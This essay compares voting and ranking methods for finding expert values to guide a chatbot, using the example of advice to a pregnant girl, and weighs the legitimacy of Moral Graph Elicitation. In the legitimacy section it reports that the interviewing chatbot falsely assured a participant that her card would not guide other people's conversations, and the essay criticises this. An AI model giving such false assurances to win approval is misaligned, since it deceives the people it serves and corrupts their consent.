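When people vote on values, a view can be more common than they expect because it is an uncommon insight or because it is embarrassing to admit, and the votes and predictions don't show which. Suppose 30 per cent of participants think the reply should start by asking the girl what she is afraid of, and the average prediction is 15 per cent. The rule would pick this answer, as an organiser would hope. The prediction may be low because people who have been frightened themselves know that others won't think of asking. But if 30 per cent think the reply should shame her, and the average prediction is 10 per cent because people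 who think this usually keep it to themselves, the rule would pick shaming her too.

The proof assumes that an answer attracts more votes if it is true than if it is false. That is plausible for state capitals, because people can learn them from maps. It may also be true of some values, if experience teaches people what helps, but the organiser was trying to find out whether experience does teach them that.

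In practice, the rule is better at picking out an insight held by a quarter of the group than one held by almost nobody. Prelec and colleagues expect people to guess an even split when they find the prediction difficult, which moves the result towards majority opinion. If only the 20 experienced people hold a view, it has 4 per cent support. If just one participant in ten guessed an even split, the average prediction would be at least 5 per cent, and the view would lose because its actual support was lower than predicted.

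Researchers could test whether the rule helps with questions close to values by choosing some that have a partial answer key. They could collect replies that girls in this position had received, along with the girls' own reports a few months later of which had helped. Participants who hadn't seen the reports would say which replies they thought had helped and predict what other participants would say. If the surprisingly popular choices matched the reports better than the majority's choices did, researchers would have some reason to trust the rule on similar questions without a key. An organiser running a moral graph could also ask people who read a transition story to predict how many others would consider the character wiser. The extra question would take a few seconds and might reveal edges that a minority understood better than everyone else.

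### Liquid democracy

Under liquid democracy, each person either votes or passes her vote to someone she trusts, who can pass it on again. Whoever finally votes casts her own vote and all the votes passed to her. For example, a participant who knows nothing about pregnancy could pass her vote to a friend who has been pregnant, and the friend could pass both votes to a midwife.

Unlike the two previous methods, this one asks people directly whom they consider more knowledgeable. But letting everyone defer to somebody better can make the group less accurate. In a group of 101 voters deciding a question with one correct answer, suppose 100 are each right 60 per cent of the time and the last is right 80 per cent of the time. If they all vote independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the 100 all pass their votes to the best voter, the group is right only 80 per cent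 of the time. Although each of them chose a more accurate delegate, the group lost the benefit of many independent opinions.

Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia proved in 2018 that this danger is hard to avoid. They assumed that people pass their votes only to more competent people they know, and that each person considers only those people when deciding. As *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (2021) summarizes their result, any such local procedure that sometimes makes delegation more accurate than direct voting will also sometimes make it less accurate, even in very large groups. The 2021 paper also finds that the problem becomes easier if people can divide a vote among several delegates, because one can then work out which divisions make the group most accurate.

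Procaccia later co-wrote a more optimistic paper, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021). In its model, voters can delegate to anyone, not just to acquaintances, and their choice of delegate is partly random. The paper shows that delegation is safe in large groups if nobody collects more than a tiny share of all the votes and the people who end up voting are better than the average member by a clear margin. It proves that several plausible patterns of delegation meet both conditions, including one in which less competent people are more likely to delegate but choose their delegates at random.

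Delegation is most useful where most people are wrong more often than right. If each of the 100 ordinary voters in the example were right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 17 per cent of the time, and passing every vote to the best voter would raise this to 80 per cent. An organiser looking for expert values suspects something similar, that most people misjudge what the girl needs. But to delegate for this reason, voters would have to know that they were likely to be wrong, and people who are wrong about a moral question often feel sure of themselves.

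Experiments can test whether people delegate sensibly, as Revel, Halpern and colleagues (2022) set out to do in *Liquid Democracy in Practice*. The results of the two experiments in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (2022) are discouraging. Participants delegated much more often than they abstained when offered abstention instead, and in the experiment that allowed an exact comparison, they delegated two to three times as often as they should have. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that in both experiments majority voting was the most accurate method, with voluntary abstention close behind and liquid democracy well below. People who abstain leave the decision to everyone who votes, so the group still draws on many opinions.

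Some delegates also collect many votes outside the laboratory. The German Pirate Party adopted a liquid democracy platform called LiquidFeedback in 2010. According to Halpern and colleagues, a linguistics professor at the University of Bamberg received so many delegations that, as *Der Spiegel* put it, his "vote was like a decree". In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Hall and Miyazaki studied 1,700 proposals and 250,000 votes from 18 online organisations that let members delegate their votes, and found that some delegates amassed considerable power. Popularity and fame probably explain part of this, and a popular or famous delegate may not have the relevant expertise.

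Choosing whoever is best on average can also lead a group to the wrong decision when the people chosen tend to be wrong at the same time. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which people delegate their votes before public news makes some voters more reliable and others less. Suppose half of a group of 10,000 are right 65 per cent of the time whatever the news. The other half are right 95 per cent of the time if the news is accurate and 45 per cent if it is misleading, and accurate and misleading news are equally likely. The second half are right 70 per cent of the time on average, so everyone in the first half delegates to them. If the news is then misleading, the group will almost certainly decide wrongly. If everyone had voted directly, the group would almost certainly have been right whether the news was accurate or misleading.

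Advisers on personal matters can be uneven in a similar way. A counsellor may be excellent with girls whose parents are supportive and bad with girls who have to hide the pregnancy. Someone who passes her vote to this counsellor gets the bad judgement along with the good, whereas an edge in a moral graph applies only in a stated context. In the most cautious of their three methods, Gilbert and colleagues recommend delegating only to people who would be better whatever the news turns out to be.

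Under liquid democracy, the 20 experienced people would hold the whole vote if each received 24 delegations. But other participants would have to know about their experience. A midwife's friends know what she does, but many women who have considered an abortion have told almost nobody, and rewarding them for announcing it to strangers would put them under pressure to do so. With a moral graph, they can contribute a values card without telling other participants who wrote it. Unlike a card, though, a delegate can respond to a question that nobody foresaw.

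### Eigenmorality

In his 2014 blog post *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wondered whether the calculation behind PageRank could make sense of a circular definition of morality, in which a moral person is someone who cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Everyone starts with the same score. People then gain points for cooperating with others, and gain more if those others have high scores. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.

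His student Tyler Singer-Clark tried this on computer programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One version of the score, "eigenjesus", never penalises a player for cooperating. The other, "eigenmoses", rewards players for refusing to cooperate with bad ones. The results mostly fit ordinary intuitions. The program that always betrayed its partner came last under both versions. The one that always cooperated came first under eigenjesus but below the middle under eigenmoses.

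Aaronson then describes a case in which the idea goes badly wrong. Suppose 98 per cent of people are always kind to one another and always cruel to the other 2 per cent, whom they recognise by a trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2 per cent are kind to each other and cruel to the majority. Both versions of the score rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil.

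Only the relative size of the two groups determines which one eigenmoses scores as moral. It counts kindness as +1 and cruelty as −1, and the scores settle, after rescaling, at +1 for each member of the majority and −1 for each member of the minority. But the opposite scores satisfy the same equations equally well. The calculation arrives at the first answer because everyone starts with equal credit and the majority has more people. The computer scientist Luca Trevisan pointed out to Aaronson that the method also can't distinguish a persecuted minority from an equally large crime syndicate that everyone hates for good reason. Aaronson suggested penalising only those who start the cruelty, without good reason to think that the other person is immoral. This would help, but it requires a record of who did what first.

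Eigenmorality scores people by how they treat others. In the same post, Aaronson also proposes eigendemocracy, which is closer to the search for experts. It defines a good decision-maker as someone whom many other good decision-makers consider good. He thinks this could do better than ordinary voting when the public already agrees about who the experts are and the experts agree with one another, but politicians do nothing.

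He also worries that this version will give evil results if the public regards people with evil beliefs as its experts, as in Nazi Germany. He replies that ordinary democracy has the same fault, and that eigendemocracy might correct it sooner. If a few members of the majority sympathise with the minority, and others respect those few as unusually enlightened, their support will carry more weight than their numbers alone would give it. This could also help the 20 experienced people, but only if at least some widely respected participants listened to them. Otherwise, they would be worse off than under an equal vote.

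Anonymous cards give a moral graph some protection in the case of the long noses. But the same majority votes on the stories, so if 98 per cent of voters think cruelty to the minority is wise, the graph's edges will point towards cruelty.

One objection to eigendemocracy applies almost as strongly to the moral graph. A commenter on the post argued that Google's rankings work because people mostly link to pages for their own reasons, not to affect the rankings. If people said whom they trusted only to influence political decisions, they could start from the outcome they wanted and claim to trust whoever favoured it. Aaronson admits that he has no very good answer. Participants in a moral graph likewise judge stories only to help produce the ranking. Paid volunteers in a small trial had little reason to cheat, but campaigners would have a reason if the result controlled a chatbot that millions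 of people use.

### Bridging

Bridging ranks statements by support across groups that usually disagree, so a large group can't push a statement to the top by numbers alone. It is best known from Polis, an online discussion tool, and Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X (formerly Twitter).

In Polis, participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. They can't reply to one another, which prevents a lot of quarrelling. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. One of its scores takes the share of people in each group who agree with a statement and multiplies those shares. The table applies that score to three invented statements about the girl's question, in a discussion where one group has 80 members and the other has 20.

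| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Agree overall | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply should be kind | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| The reply should ask what she is afraid of before giving information | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| The reply should start with the address of a clinic | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 |

A simple vote ranks giving the clinic's address above asking about her fears, although nearly all of the smaller group object to giving the address. Bridging reverses this order, which seems an improvement. But it ranks "the reply should be kind" first, and a chatbot can learn almost nothing from that.

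Community Notes reaches a similar result by a different calculation. Users write notes on posts that they think are misleading, and other users rate the notes. The software explains each rating as a sum:

rating = general average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

It estimates all of these from the ratings, so nobody has to say which party they support. If a note is popular only with people who share its viewpoint, the last term accounts for its ratings and its estimated helpfulness stays low. X shows a note to everyone only if that estimate is high.

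Klingefjord and colleagues object that bridging finds agreement on statements that are too vague to be useful. They cite a 2023 project in which Anthropic used Polis to collect principles for a chatbot from the public. The results included "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". They doubt that two people who vote for such a statement necessarily have the same value in mind. They also argue that looking for common ground ignores moral learning, because people with a wiser view may not yet have persuaded anyone else.

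The first objection is right that those statements are vague, but the bridging score may not be the cause. Participants in the project were free to write whatever they liked, and some of what they wrote was vague. Another statement on the list, that the AI should not give advice, is clear, though unhelpful to the girl. An organiser could apply the bridging score to values cards, ranking each by how many Republicans and how many Democrats would select it, without making the cards any less specific. Moral graphs can also include vague values, since "Informed Autonomy" would suit almost any request for advice.

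Community Notes shows that people can agree across a divide on something specific. Raters have no reason to call a note helpful if it only says "be careful what you believe," and the notes that succeed tend to identify a particular error and link to a source. When the two sides can't agree on a note, it doesn't appear, and this happens to most proposed notes. The main drawback of bridging here is therefore that notes are missing, not that they are vague, and missing notes are a serious problem when a false claim is spreading. In 2025, Meta began testing a similar system in the United States using X's published algorithm.

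X also began a trial in 2025 in which AI programs write notes and people rate them. As with the stories in a moral graph, there is a risk that a model will write what people approve of, whether or not it is right. Bridging offers a little more protection, because people who are inclined to distrust a note for opposite reasons have to approve of it. The organisers of a moral graph could do the same by requiring each edge to have a majority among religious participants and among non-religious participants, as well as overall.

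The second objection is harder to answer. In the United States of 1850, any statement about slavery that both slaveholders and abolitionists supported would have been nearly useless, and the abolitionists were right. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who have done the most to develop the idea of bridging, want it to increase understanding and trust between people who disagree. That is a worthwhile aim, but a different one from finding out who is right. A company may reasonably want its chatbot to follow values that nobody strongly objects to, and accept that some will be less wise than what a few people already know.

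The influence of the 20 experienced people depends largely on how the software draws the groups. If it scatters them among the supporters and opponents of abortion, they get no protection as a group, and their idea succeeds only if most people on both sides agree with it after reading it. That could happen, because people can recognise a good suggestion they would never have made. But a Polis statement gives them very little help in doing so, because it comes without the reasons that a values card or a story might provide. If the software did identify the 20 as a separate group, they could block whatever they all opposed, but they would still have to persuade the others to get their own idea adopted.

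| Method | What it ranks | What it assumes | How it treats a small group with a sound insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural consensus theory | People, by how well they match others, and then answers | One correct set of answers, and people who answer independently | Gives its members low competence and less weight than an equal vote would |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Answers, by how far they exceed predictions | A view is more common if it is true, and people can predict how others will answer | Can let it win, but easily misses a group of a few per cent |
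| Liquid democracy | People, by the votes that others pass to them | Voters can identify better judges, and few people collect most of the votes | Gives it great influence if others know who its members are, and little if they don't |
| Eigenmorality | People, by how they treat others with high scores | The larger network of mutual cooperation is the good one | Can score its members as wicked if the majority mistreats them |
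| Eigendemocracy | People, by the regard of those whom others regard highly | People say honestly whom they trust, and they trust the right people | Helps it if respected people outside the group listen |
| Bridging | Statements, by support across opposed groups | Agreement between opponents is worth more than a large total | Lets it block proposals if the software recognises it as a group, but not win without persuading others |
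| Moral Graph Elicitation | Values cards, by judgements of which is wiser | Participants can recognise a wiser value, and the stories don't mislead them | Lets its card win with few direct votes if readers judge it wiser than popular ones |

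## Arguments about legitimacy

Even if one of these methods found the wisest value on every question, someone whose own value ranked lower could still ask why she should accept the result. In the 2023 trial, the card "Religious Adherence" ranked below "Faith-anchored personal growth", which gives weight to a person's own conscience. The woman whose value was on the lower card looks to the Bible for answers instead. If a company trained its chatbot on the graph, the chatbot might give her daughter advice that she herself considers sinful, and the company could tell her only that other people had judged it wiser.

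### Being legitimate and seeming legitimate

People can misjudge whether a decision is legitimate. Voters who wrongly believe that the winners stole an election will reject a result they ought to accept, and a crowd may cheer a ruler who has secretly rigged the count. Philosophers mostly ask whether people should accept a decision, while sociologists who follow Max Weber ask whether people do accept it.

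Klingefjord and colleagues define input legitimacy sociologically, so a process has it if participants believe that the organisers collected input from an appropriate group and counted it appropriately. A questionnaire can easily measure this belief, but the belief may be mistaken. The woman in the printed interview gave her final approval after the chatbot had falsely told her that her card wouldn't guide other people's conversations. If she then reported in a survey that she was satisfied, the process would score higher without having treated her any better.

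The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) explains in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* why such surveys can't settle the matter. She distinguishes the empirical question of whether citizens trust a process from the normative question of whether anyone may expect them to defer to it, which only arguments can answer. She says the impressions of political philosophers can't settle it either. Beliefs can still be useful evidence. If people who understand a process still call it fair after losing under it, a critic should be able to explain what they have missed.

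### Input, throughput and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy when discussing whether the European Union is democratic. Input legitimacy comes from who took part in a decision and how, while output legitimacy comes from the quality of the result. A town could choose a clinic's site by vote or hire a planner to find the place that most patients can reach, and each method would give residents a different reason to accept the site.

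Schmidt (2012), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on how well, openly and accountably officials run the process between input and output, and on whether they listen to the people it affects. Good results and wide participation can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Good administration can't make up for a failure in either, but bad administration can discredit both, as when people stop trusting a vote after learning that the clerks took bribes.

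| Type | What it depends on | What to ask about the girl's question |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Who took part, and whether their views counted | Were 500 American adults an appropriate group? |
| Throughput | How the organisers handled the contributions | Did the cards record what people meant, and were the stories fair? |
| Output | The quality of the result | Do the chatbot's replies help girls in this position? |

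Klingefjord and colleagues use only input and output legitimacy. They treat participants' opinions about where their values ended up in the graph as evidence of output legitimacy, but those opinions seem to be mostly about throughput. The girl never sees the graph, and for her the output is the reply she gets. The team acknowledges that full output legitimacy would depend on what people think of a model trained on the graph, and on the model's effects on society. The team also didn't ask participants whether it had consulted an appropriate group.

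### The case for accepting a low ranking

The features that Klingefjord and colleagues emphasise suggest the following argument:

1. Everyone whom the result affects may contribute a value.
2. No contribution gets extra weight in advance because of who made it.
3. Participants see reasons for putting one value above another before they judge.
4. Anyone can trace a ranked value back to the cards and votes behind it.
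5. So someone whose value ranked lower had the same chance as everybody else, and can find out what ranked above it and why.
6. So she has good reason to accept the result, even if she still prefers her own value.

With a moral graph, a participant whose value lost could look up her card, read the story that links it to the card above, and see how many people agreed. People on the losing side usually get less than this, since an ordinary vote produces only totals and a company that writes its chatbot's rules in private may explain nothing.

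Step 1 describes the design more accurately than it describes the trial. In its design post, the Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that helping to build a moral graph will one day be as common as voting. It also says that people won't let a small team at OpenAI decide which replies are wise unless everyone can see how they contributed, or could have contributed. The trial recruited Americans who had signed up for paid studies on Prolific, so most of the chatbot's users had no chance to take part. Prolific accepts only adults, so the girl couldn't have taken part if she is under 18.

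Step 4 is true of the graph but may not be true of a chatbot's replies. Klingefjord and colleagues print a conversation in which GPT-4, with no extra training, looks up cards that suit each moment and writes its replies from them. A reader can see which card it used for each reply. But the team wants to train a model on the graph, which would mix the cards' influence with everything else the model has learned, so nobody could be sure that a particular reply came from a particular card.

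Even if steps 1 to 5 were true, step 6 might not follow. A fair chance and a clear explanation make a loss easier to accept, but they don't show that the winners are entitled to impose their view.

### Being right and being in charge

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, gives "authority" and "legitimacy" strict meanings. Authority is the moral power to require people to do something by commanding it. A state's commands are legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. He accepts that some people know better than others what the state should do, but thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that they should rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. His argument is roughly this:

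1. Some people know better than others what should be done.
2. Nobody has authority over other people without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept.
3. Whichever group claims to know better, some people with qualified points of view can doubt that it does.
4. So knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone authority.

Religion illustrates step 2. If one religion were true and knowledge gave authority, its followers should rule everyone else, including people who sincerely don't believe in it. Estlund thinks that even if the pope knew God's will, nobody would be permitted to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. A point of view can therefore be qualified without being true. But some points of view are disqualified, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others, because otherwise a Nazi could veto any justification.

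Estlund leaves open exactly which views are disqualified. The woman with the Christian card seems qualified, since she doesn't want to dominate anyone. It is less clear whether a participant who wants the chatbot to shame the girl qualifies.

Moral Graph Elicitation does fairly well by this standard, because it doesn't require the Christian woman to accept that women who have considered an abortion are wiser than she is. Estlund calls such comparisons between citizens invidious, and regards avoiding them as an advantage of democracy. But the Christian woman would still have to accept that the process tends to find better values, and she might reasonably doubt this too.

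The organisers may not be able to avoid the issue by claiming only that the process is fair. Estlund argues that tossing a coin is also fair, and much cheaper than an election. The organisers could similarly put all the participants' names in a hat, draw one and use her card. Few people would accept the result, presumably because they expect a process to respond to reasons and do better than chance.

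Estlund concludes that a decision can bind people even when it is wrong, if it comes from a procedure with some tendency to get things right and this tendency is recognisable from all qualified points of view. His model is a jury trial. A jailer who privately knows that a convicted man is innocent may not simply release him, because the verdict has moral force within certain limits. The verdict would have no such force if the court had drawn lots. Similarly, someone may have to pay a somewhat unjust tax if a properly working democracy has heard her objections and passed the law anyway.

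If this is right, the woman might have a duty to accept even a mistaken ranking, but the organisers would first have to show publicly that their process does better than chance. So far, the evidence that it finds expert values is that one value rose on one question. A jury also hears both sides and watches each cross-examine the other's witnesses, whereas participants who read a transition story get only the case for change. Reverse stories would therefore make the process fairer as well as more accurate.

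Estlund's argument is about states, which can put people in prison, and it seems not to apply to one chatbot among many, which a user can close and ignore. But the Meaning Alignment Institute's design post describes models that would sometimes refuse what users ask, and that would exercise moral judgement within military, political and financial chains of command. Someone whose loan depended on such a model couldn't avoid its decision by closing the chat.

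*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection doesn't rule out every form of government by the knowledgeable. Giving educated people extra votes, for example, is harder to rule out than giving them all the power. *Authority and Expertise* argues against rule by experts without relying on a requirement of general acceptability. It argues that an expert's authority could be justified only as a correction for other people's unreliability, and that this justification fails if people who adopt a policy of obeying the expert face very similar problems. For instance, someone who judges moral questions badly may be just as bad at judging whom to obey.

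This argument may be more useful here than Estlund's, because it doesn't need a list of disqualified views. It also suggests that defenders of a moral graph have to show that, if ordinary people can't be relied on to answer the girl well, they are at least more reliable at recognising a good answer than at producing one.

### Blind deference

Lafont objects to institutions that expect citizens to defer blindly. Citizens defer blindly, in her sense, when they have no reason to expect that the person they defer to will decide as they would themselves after thinking the matter through with the relevant information. A voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows nothing about pensions and follows a party that shares her aims does not. Deferring to someone because one believes they are usually right can still be blind, since the right decision might conflict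 with one's own interests and values.

Lafont (2017) argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* that letting mini-publics make binding decisions would make the whole political system less legitimate. She argues that unless a mini-public is unanimous, an outsider has no more reason to expect to agree with its majority than with its minority. Suppose that 65 per cent of voters would support a measure on their own judgement, and another 15 per cent support it only because a mini-public recommended it. The measure's opponents then appear to face 80 per cent support, although 15 points of that reflect no opinion about the measure itself.

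A moral graph shows people very few reasons. Each participant read only three stories, and most users of a chatbot trained on the graph would read none. If Lafont demanded that everyone see all the reasons, the process would clearly fail.

Her demand is weaker than that, and a moral graph can partly meet it in a way that a mini-public's recommendation can't. A user could find the card closest to her view and follow the edges upwards from it. If people who share her value judged another one wiser, she has some reason to expect that she would agree after reflection. The software tends to show people stories close to their own cards, which is a weakness for learning what the whole public thinks, but it helps here because many of the voters on an edge will resemble her. This reason becomes weaker with each further edge and doesn't help someone whose value isn't in the graph. Publishing the votes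 on every edge, and the values of the people who disagreed, would help her guess which side she would have taken.

Lafont also denies that people can make a view their own by accepting it blindly. The political theorist Robert Goodin had suggested the case of a citizen who cares above all that decisions are correct and believes that majorities are usually right. Lafont thinks that even this citizen does not govern herself by accepting whatever the majority decides. To make a decision her own, she has to fit it together with her other beliefs, which requires knowing the reasons for it. For example, if she accepts that gene editing of embryos is permissible, she needs to know whether this is because it is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its risks, since each reason has different consequences for other questions.

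"Informed Autonomy", the value most common among experienced participants, has the same difficulty. Some people may support it because they think the decision belongs to the girl, and others because they think a chatbot knows too little about her to recommend anything. If the first reason is right, a close friend shouldn't steer her either, but if only the second is, a friend who knows her well perhaps should. A user who learns only that this value won can't tell which reason to accept.

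Powerful people also owe an explanation to those they overrule, even when they are sure they are right. Lafont's example is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. She should answer his actual concerns so that he can come to accept the rule. Listening to him also allows him to correct her when she is wrong, for example if she forbade him to be a vegan and he had the better arguments. By this standard, the interview with the Christian woman went badly, because the chatbot answered her objection with a false assurance. It should have told her honestly that the model serves people of many religions, explained why, and recorded that she still objected.

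### Taking someone's word on a moral question

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills considers whether people should adopt a moral view because someone else holds it. She describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat until a trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong. Eleanor believes her friend without working out why it is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding. Eleanor can't explain in her own words what is wrong with it, or work out what to think about leather. Hills thinks people have strong reasons to seek this understanding, partly because acting well involves acting for the right reasons.

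David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that refusing to defer can put other people at risk. Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a war and knows that a friend judges such questions better. If he insists on his own judgement, he is more likely to support an unjust war. Enoch agrees that moral understanding is valuable, but thinks nobody should pursue it at the expense of those who might be wronged.

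Enoch's argument seems stronger when a mistake would hurt somebody else, as a chatbot's bad answer would hurt the girl. A designer who had good evidence that experienced women knew what would help her should follow their advice, even if he didn't fully understand it. But the credentials problem is a reason to think such evidence will be hard to get.

Recognising a wiser value may not be deference. Many students can follow a proof they could never have found, and once they follow it, they don't have to trust the teacher. A participant who reads a card about asking the girl what she is afraid of, and sees why this would help, is in a similar position. The participant doesn't know who wrote the card, so they can't be relying on the author's reputation.

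A good story can make readers feel that they understand when they don't. Hills's account suggests a test for this. After reading a story, participants could explain what a chatbot should notice in a new case, such as a boy who has just learned that his girlfriend is pregnant, and why. If the participants' explanations are no better than those of people who read only the original card, they have probably accepted what GPT-4 wrote without understanding the reasons for it.

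Participants also defer to others on most of the graph, because their judgements combine with other people's to raise the ranking of values they have never read. A user who follows the chatbot's advice without asking for its reasons defers more completely than participants do.

### What the organisers still decide

No participant in the trial had extra weight, but the team made several choices beforehand, including which questions to ask, that affect whose values are likely to win. The girl asks for advice, so people who once needed such advice have relevant experience. If her father had asked what he should say to her, parents would have had more relevant experience. If she had asked whether the unborn child has a right to life, it is unclear whose experience would have helped.

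The interview also treats what a person should consider as a guide to what a chatbot should consider. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the two may differ and mention therapy as a possible example. A woman who comforts a frightened friend by describing her own abortion may be doing the right thing, but a chatbot has no such experience to describe.

The team defines a "wiser" value as one that clarifies or balances an earlier value. This definition suits people who think of moral growth as taking more into account, but not someone who believes in an absolute command, because she thinks nothing should be balanced against it. She might instead say that people grow wiser when they stop making exceptions. Under her definition, the edge between "Religious Adherence" and "Faith-anchored personal growth" might point the other way.

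GPT-4, which proposed the comparisons and wrote the stories in favour of them, comes closest to being an appointed expert. Participants can reject a comparison, but they can't vote on one that GPT-4 didn't propose. The organisers then choose the ranking algorithm, which can change the winner.

I think the organisers have partly removed the prior definition of experts and partly moved it into the design. Nobody has to hold a qualification or belong to a particular group, and a midwife, a pastor or a woman who has told nobody about her abortion could each write the winning card. But the organisers have decided in advance what a wise value looks like, and therefore who is likely to produce one. People have an advantage if they can describe what they pay attention to and if their values leave room for other people's concerns.

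This still improves on appointing a panel, because the rules apply to everyone and other researchers can change them to see what happens. But the organisers' influence is harder to notice. An opponent of abortion can see at once that a panel has no pastors, but she would have to read the technical paper to find out that the stories were meant to make each change look like a gain in wisdom.

The organisers could invite people who expect to lose, and ask them to help write the questions and define "wiser". They could also run the process in eight versions, covering every combination of two wordings of each question, two models to write the stories and two ranking algorithms. If the same value won in all eight, those choices would probably not explain its success. If it won in only four, users should know that before anyone calls it the wisest.

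### Conflicts that somebody has to lose

The Meaning Alignment Institute distinguishes between using democracy to find an outcome that balances everyone's concerns and using it to decide who wins and who loses, as when the public tries to stop its rulers from harming it. The institute says that its process suits only the first use and should resist misuse by the powerful against the powerless or by majorities against minorities.

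The process filters out conflicts at several points. The interview looks for personal values and leaves out a group's political goals. Participants then select the values they think are wise, regardless of what would benefit them or their group. When they compare values, they look for one that includes the concerns of another, which assumes that such a value exists. These filters may help people who have exaggerated their differences, but they can also hide a real conflict.

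A company might want to know how its chatbot should respond to landlords who ask for help evicting tenants. Landlords and tenants might all endorse a card about communicating honestly and treating people with dignity. The chatbot would then write courteous eviction letters, and the tenants would still lose their homes. A process that looks for shared values could easily miss that the tenants' main interest was in whether the chatbot should help at all.

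Estlund notes that philosophers sometimes test a principle by imagining that everyone it affects has a veto, so that a single victim of a cruel proposal can block it. Real democracies can't give everyone a veto, because unreasonable people would use it to block good proposals. Under majority rule, the victim therefore depends on other people caring about justice. A minority in a moral graph likewise depends on other participants to notice how a popular value would harm it.

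Someone has to decide whether a question is of this kind. If the organisers decide beforehand, they have another important power. If they wait for cycles to appear in the graph, they may miss a conflict in which one side is much larger or better organised. The girl's question is a borderline case. Most participants could regard it as a search for good advice, but someone who believes that the unborn child has rights thinks that the party with the most to lose can't take part.

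The team suggests either voting or separate models for conflicts that the process can't resolve. Voting at least makes clear that one side has lost. Separate models would let the Christian woman use a chatbot that reflects her beliefs, though she would still object to chatbots that encourage other religions. When the team leaves a conflict out of the graph, it says that this allows for the model's discretion, but in practice the company that trains the model would then have considerable influence over the answer.

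The institute also acknowledges in its design post that wisdom and democratic legitimacy may diverge, since a value far up the graph may have few direct supporters. It doesn't know whether people would think the process favours certain groups, or whether they could accept it even if it produced good results. One reader who commented on the post thought instead that the public isn't wise enough to guide AI and wanted wise elders to do it, but didn't explain how everyone else would agree on who they are.

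On Estlund's account, a legitimate procedure need only be the most accurate of those that all qualified points of view could accept. A company could therefore have good reason to follow a value with broad support even if it suspected that a less popular one was wiser. But people with rare experience may then lose, as they would in an ordinary vote.

A company could reduce this drawback by publishing the graph's highest-ranked values, with the reasons for and against them, before users or their representatives choose. The 480 people without the experience could then learn from the 20 who have it without first agreeing to defer to them. This would take longer, and many users would ignore the material, but those who read it might come to hold the winning value themselves.

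The graph should also stay open to challenge. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) suggests that protecting dissent both respects the dissenter's rights and gives the public a chance to find and correct its mistakes. If participants could submit their own stories, the Christian woman might write one about someone who becomes wiser by no longer making exceptions to her faith. Other participants could then judge it alongside the story that put her value below another.

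## How people have rated such processes

Only surveys and experiments can show whether people actually accept a low ranking. After the 2023 trial, Klingefjord and colleagues asked all participants to rate it from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement. They found that 89.1 per cent felt well represented, 75.2 per cent gained respect for the other participants, and 70.3 per cent learned something about other people's values. The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that 71 per cent thought the process had clarified their thinking.

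With about 500 answers, these figures should be accurate to within three or four percentage points, so most participants clearly liked the process. But the developers sometimes claim more in their summaries than the answers support.

| Result | How the developers summarise it | What they asked participants |
|---|---|---|
| 89.1% | Participants felt well represented by the process | Whether the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about |
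| 75% | Participants gained substantial respect for people across the political divide | Whether they gained respect for other participants on seeing their values |
| 89% | Participants thought the final moral graph was fair | Whether their own value, shown with two others, was in a fair position |
| 89% | Participants with a less wise value preferred the winning value to their own | Apparently the same question about their own value's position |

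### What participants approved of

The paper prints only one question about whether participants felt represented, and the 89.1 per cent presumably comes from it. Someone could truthfully answer yes and still object to everything that happened to her value afterwards. For example, the woman who wanted her card to apply only to Christians could have said that it expressed what she cared about without agreeing to its use with Muslims.

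The claim about the political divide has the weakest support. The team asked about respect for other participants in general, and the values cards didn't show party affiliation, so a Democrat who admired a card couldn't tell whether it came from a Republican. The software also picked cards and stories close to the reader's own value, so much of the respect may have been for people who already thought similarly. GPT-4 worded the cards, so some participants may have been admiring its prose.

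People in both parties thought better of strangers after the process, Democrats more so than Republicans. Republicans endorsed their own values more strongly and were more likely to find the process clarifying. They were also especially willing to trust it to create a wise version of ChatGPT. This is some evidence against the worry that conservatives would feel a chatbot was trying to convert them.

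Participants from both parties thought their own contributions would probably make it into that wiser ChatGPT. The institute is especially proud of this result, because it believes most voters don't think their votes matter. But the trial had only 500 participants, far fewer than the millions who vote in a national election. If helping to build a moral graph became as common as voting, as the institute hopes, each person would have good reason to expect less influence.

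Participants have also rated other processes of this kind favourably. When Konya and colleagues tested their method of writing chatbot policies, 87 per cent of participants found it enjoyable or meaningful, 75 per cent trusted it, and 79 per cent believed the organisers would use their contributions appropriately. Trust was lowest in the first stage, at 69 per cent, and highest in the third, at 82 per cent, perhaps because people in the later dialogues had something more definite to judge. The questions differ too much to show which process people liked better, but the similar results suggest that paid volunteers usually speak well of an unusual and well-meant task they have just finished.

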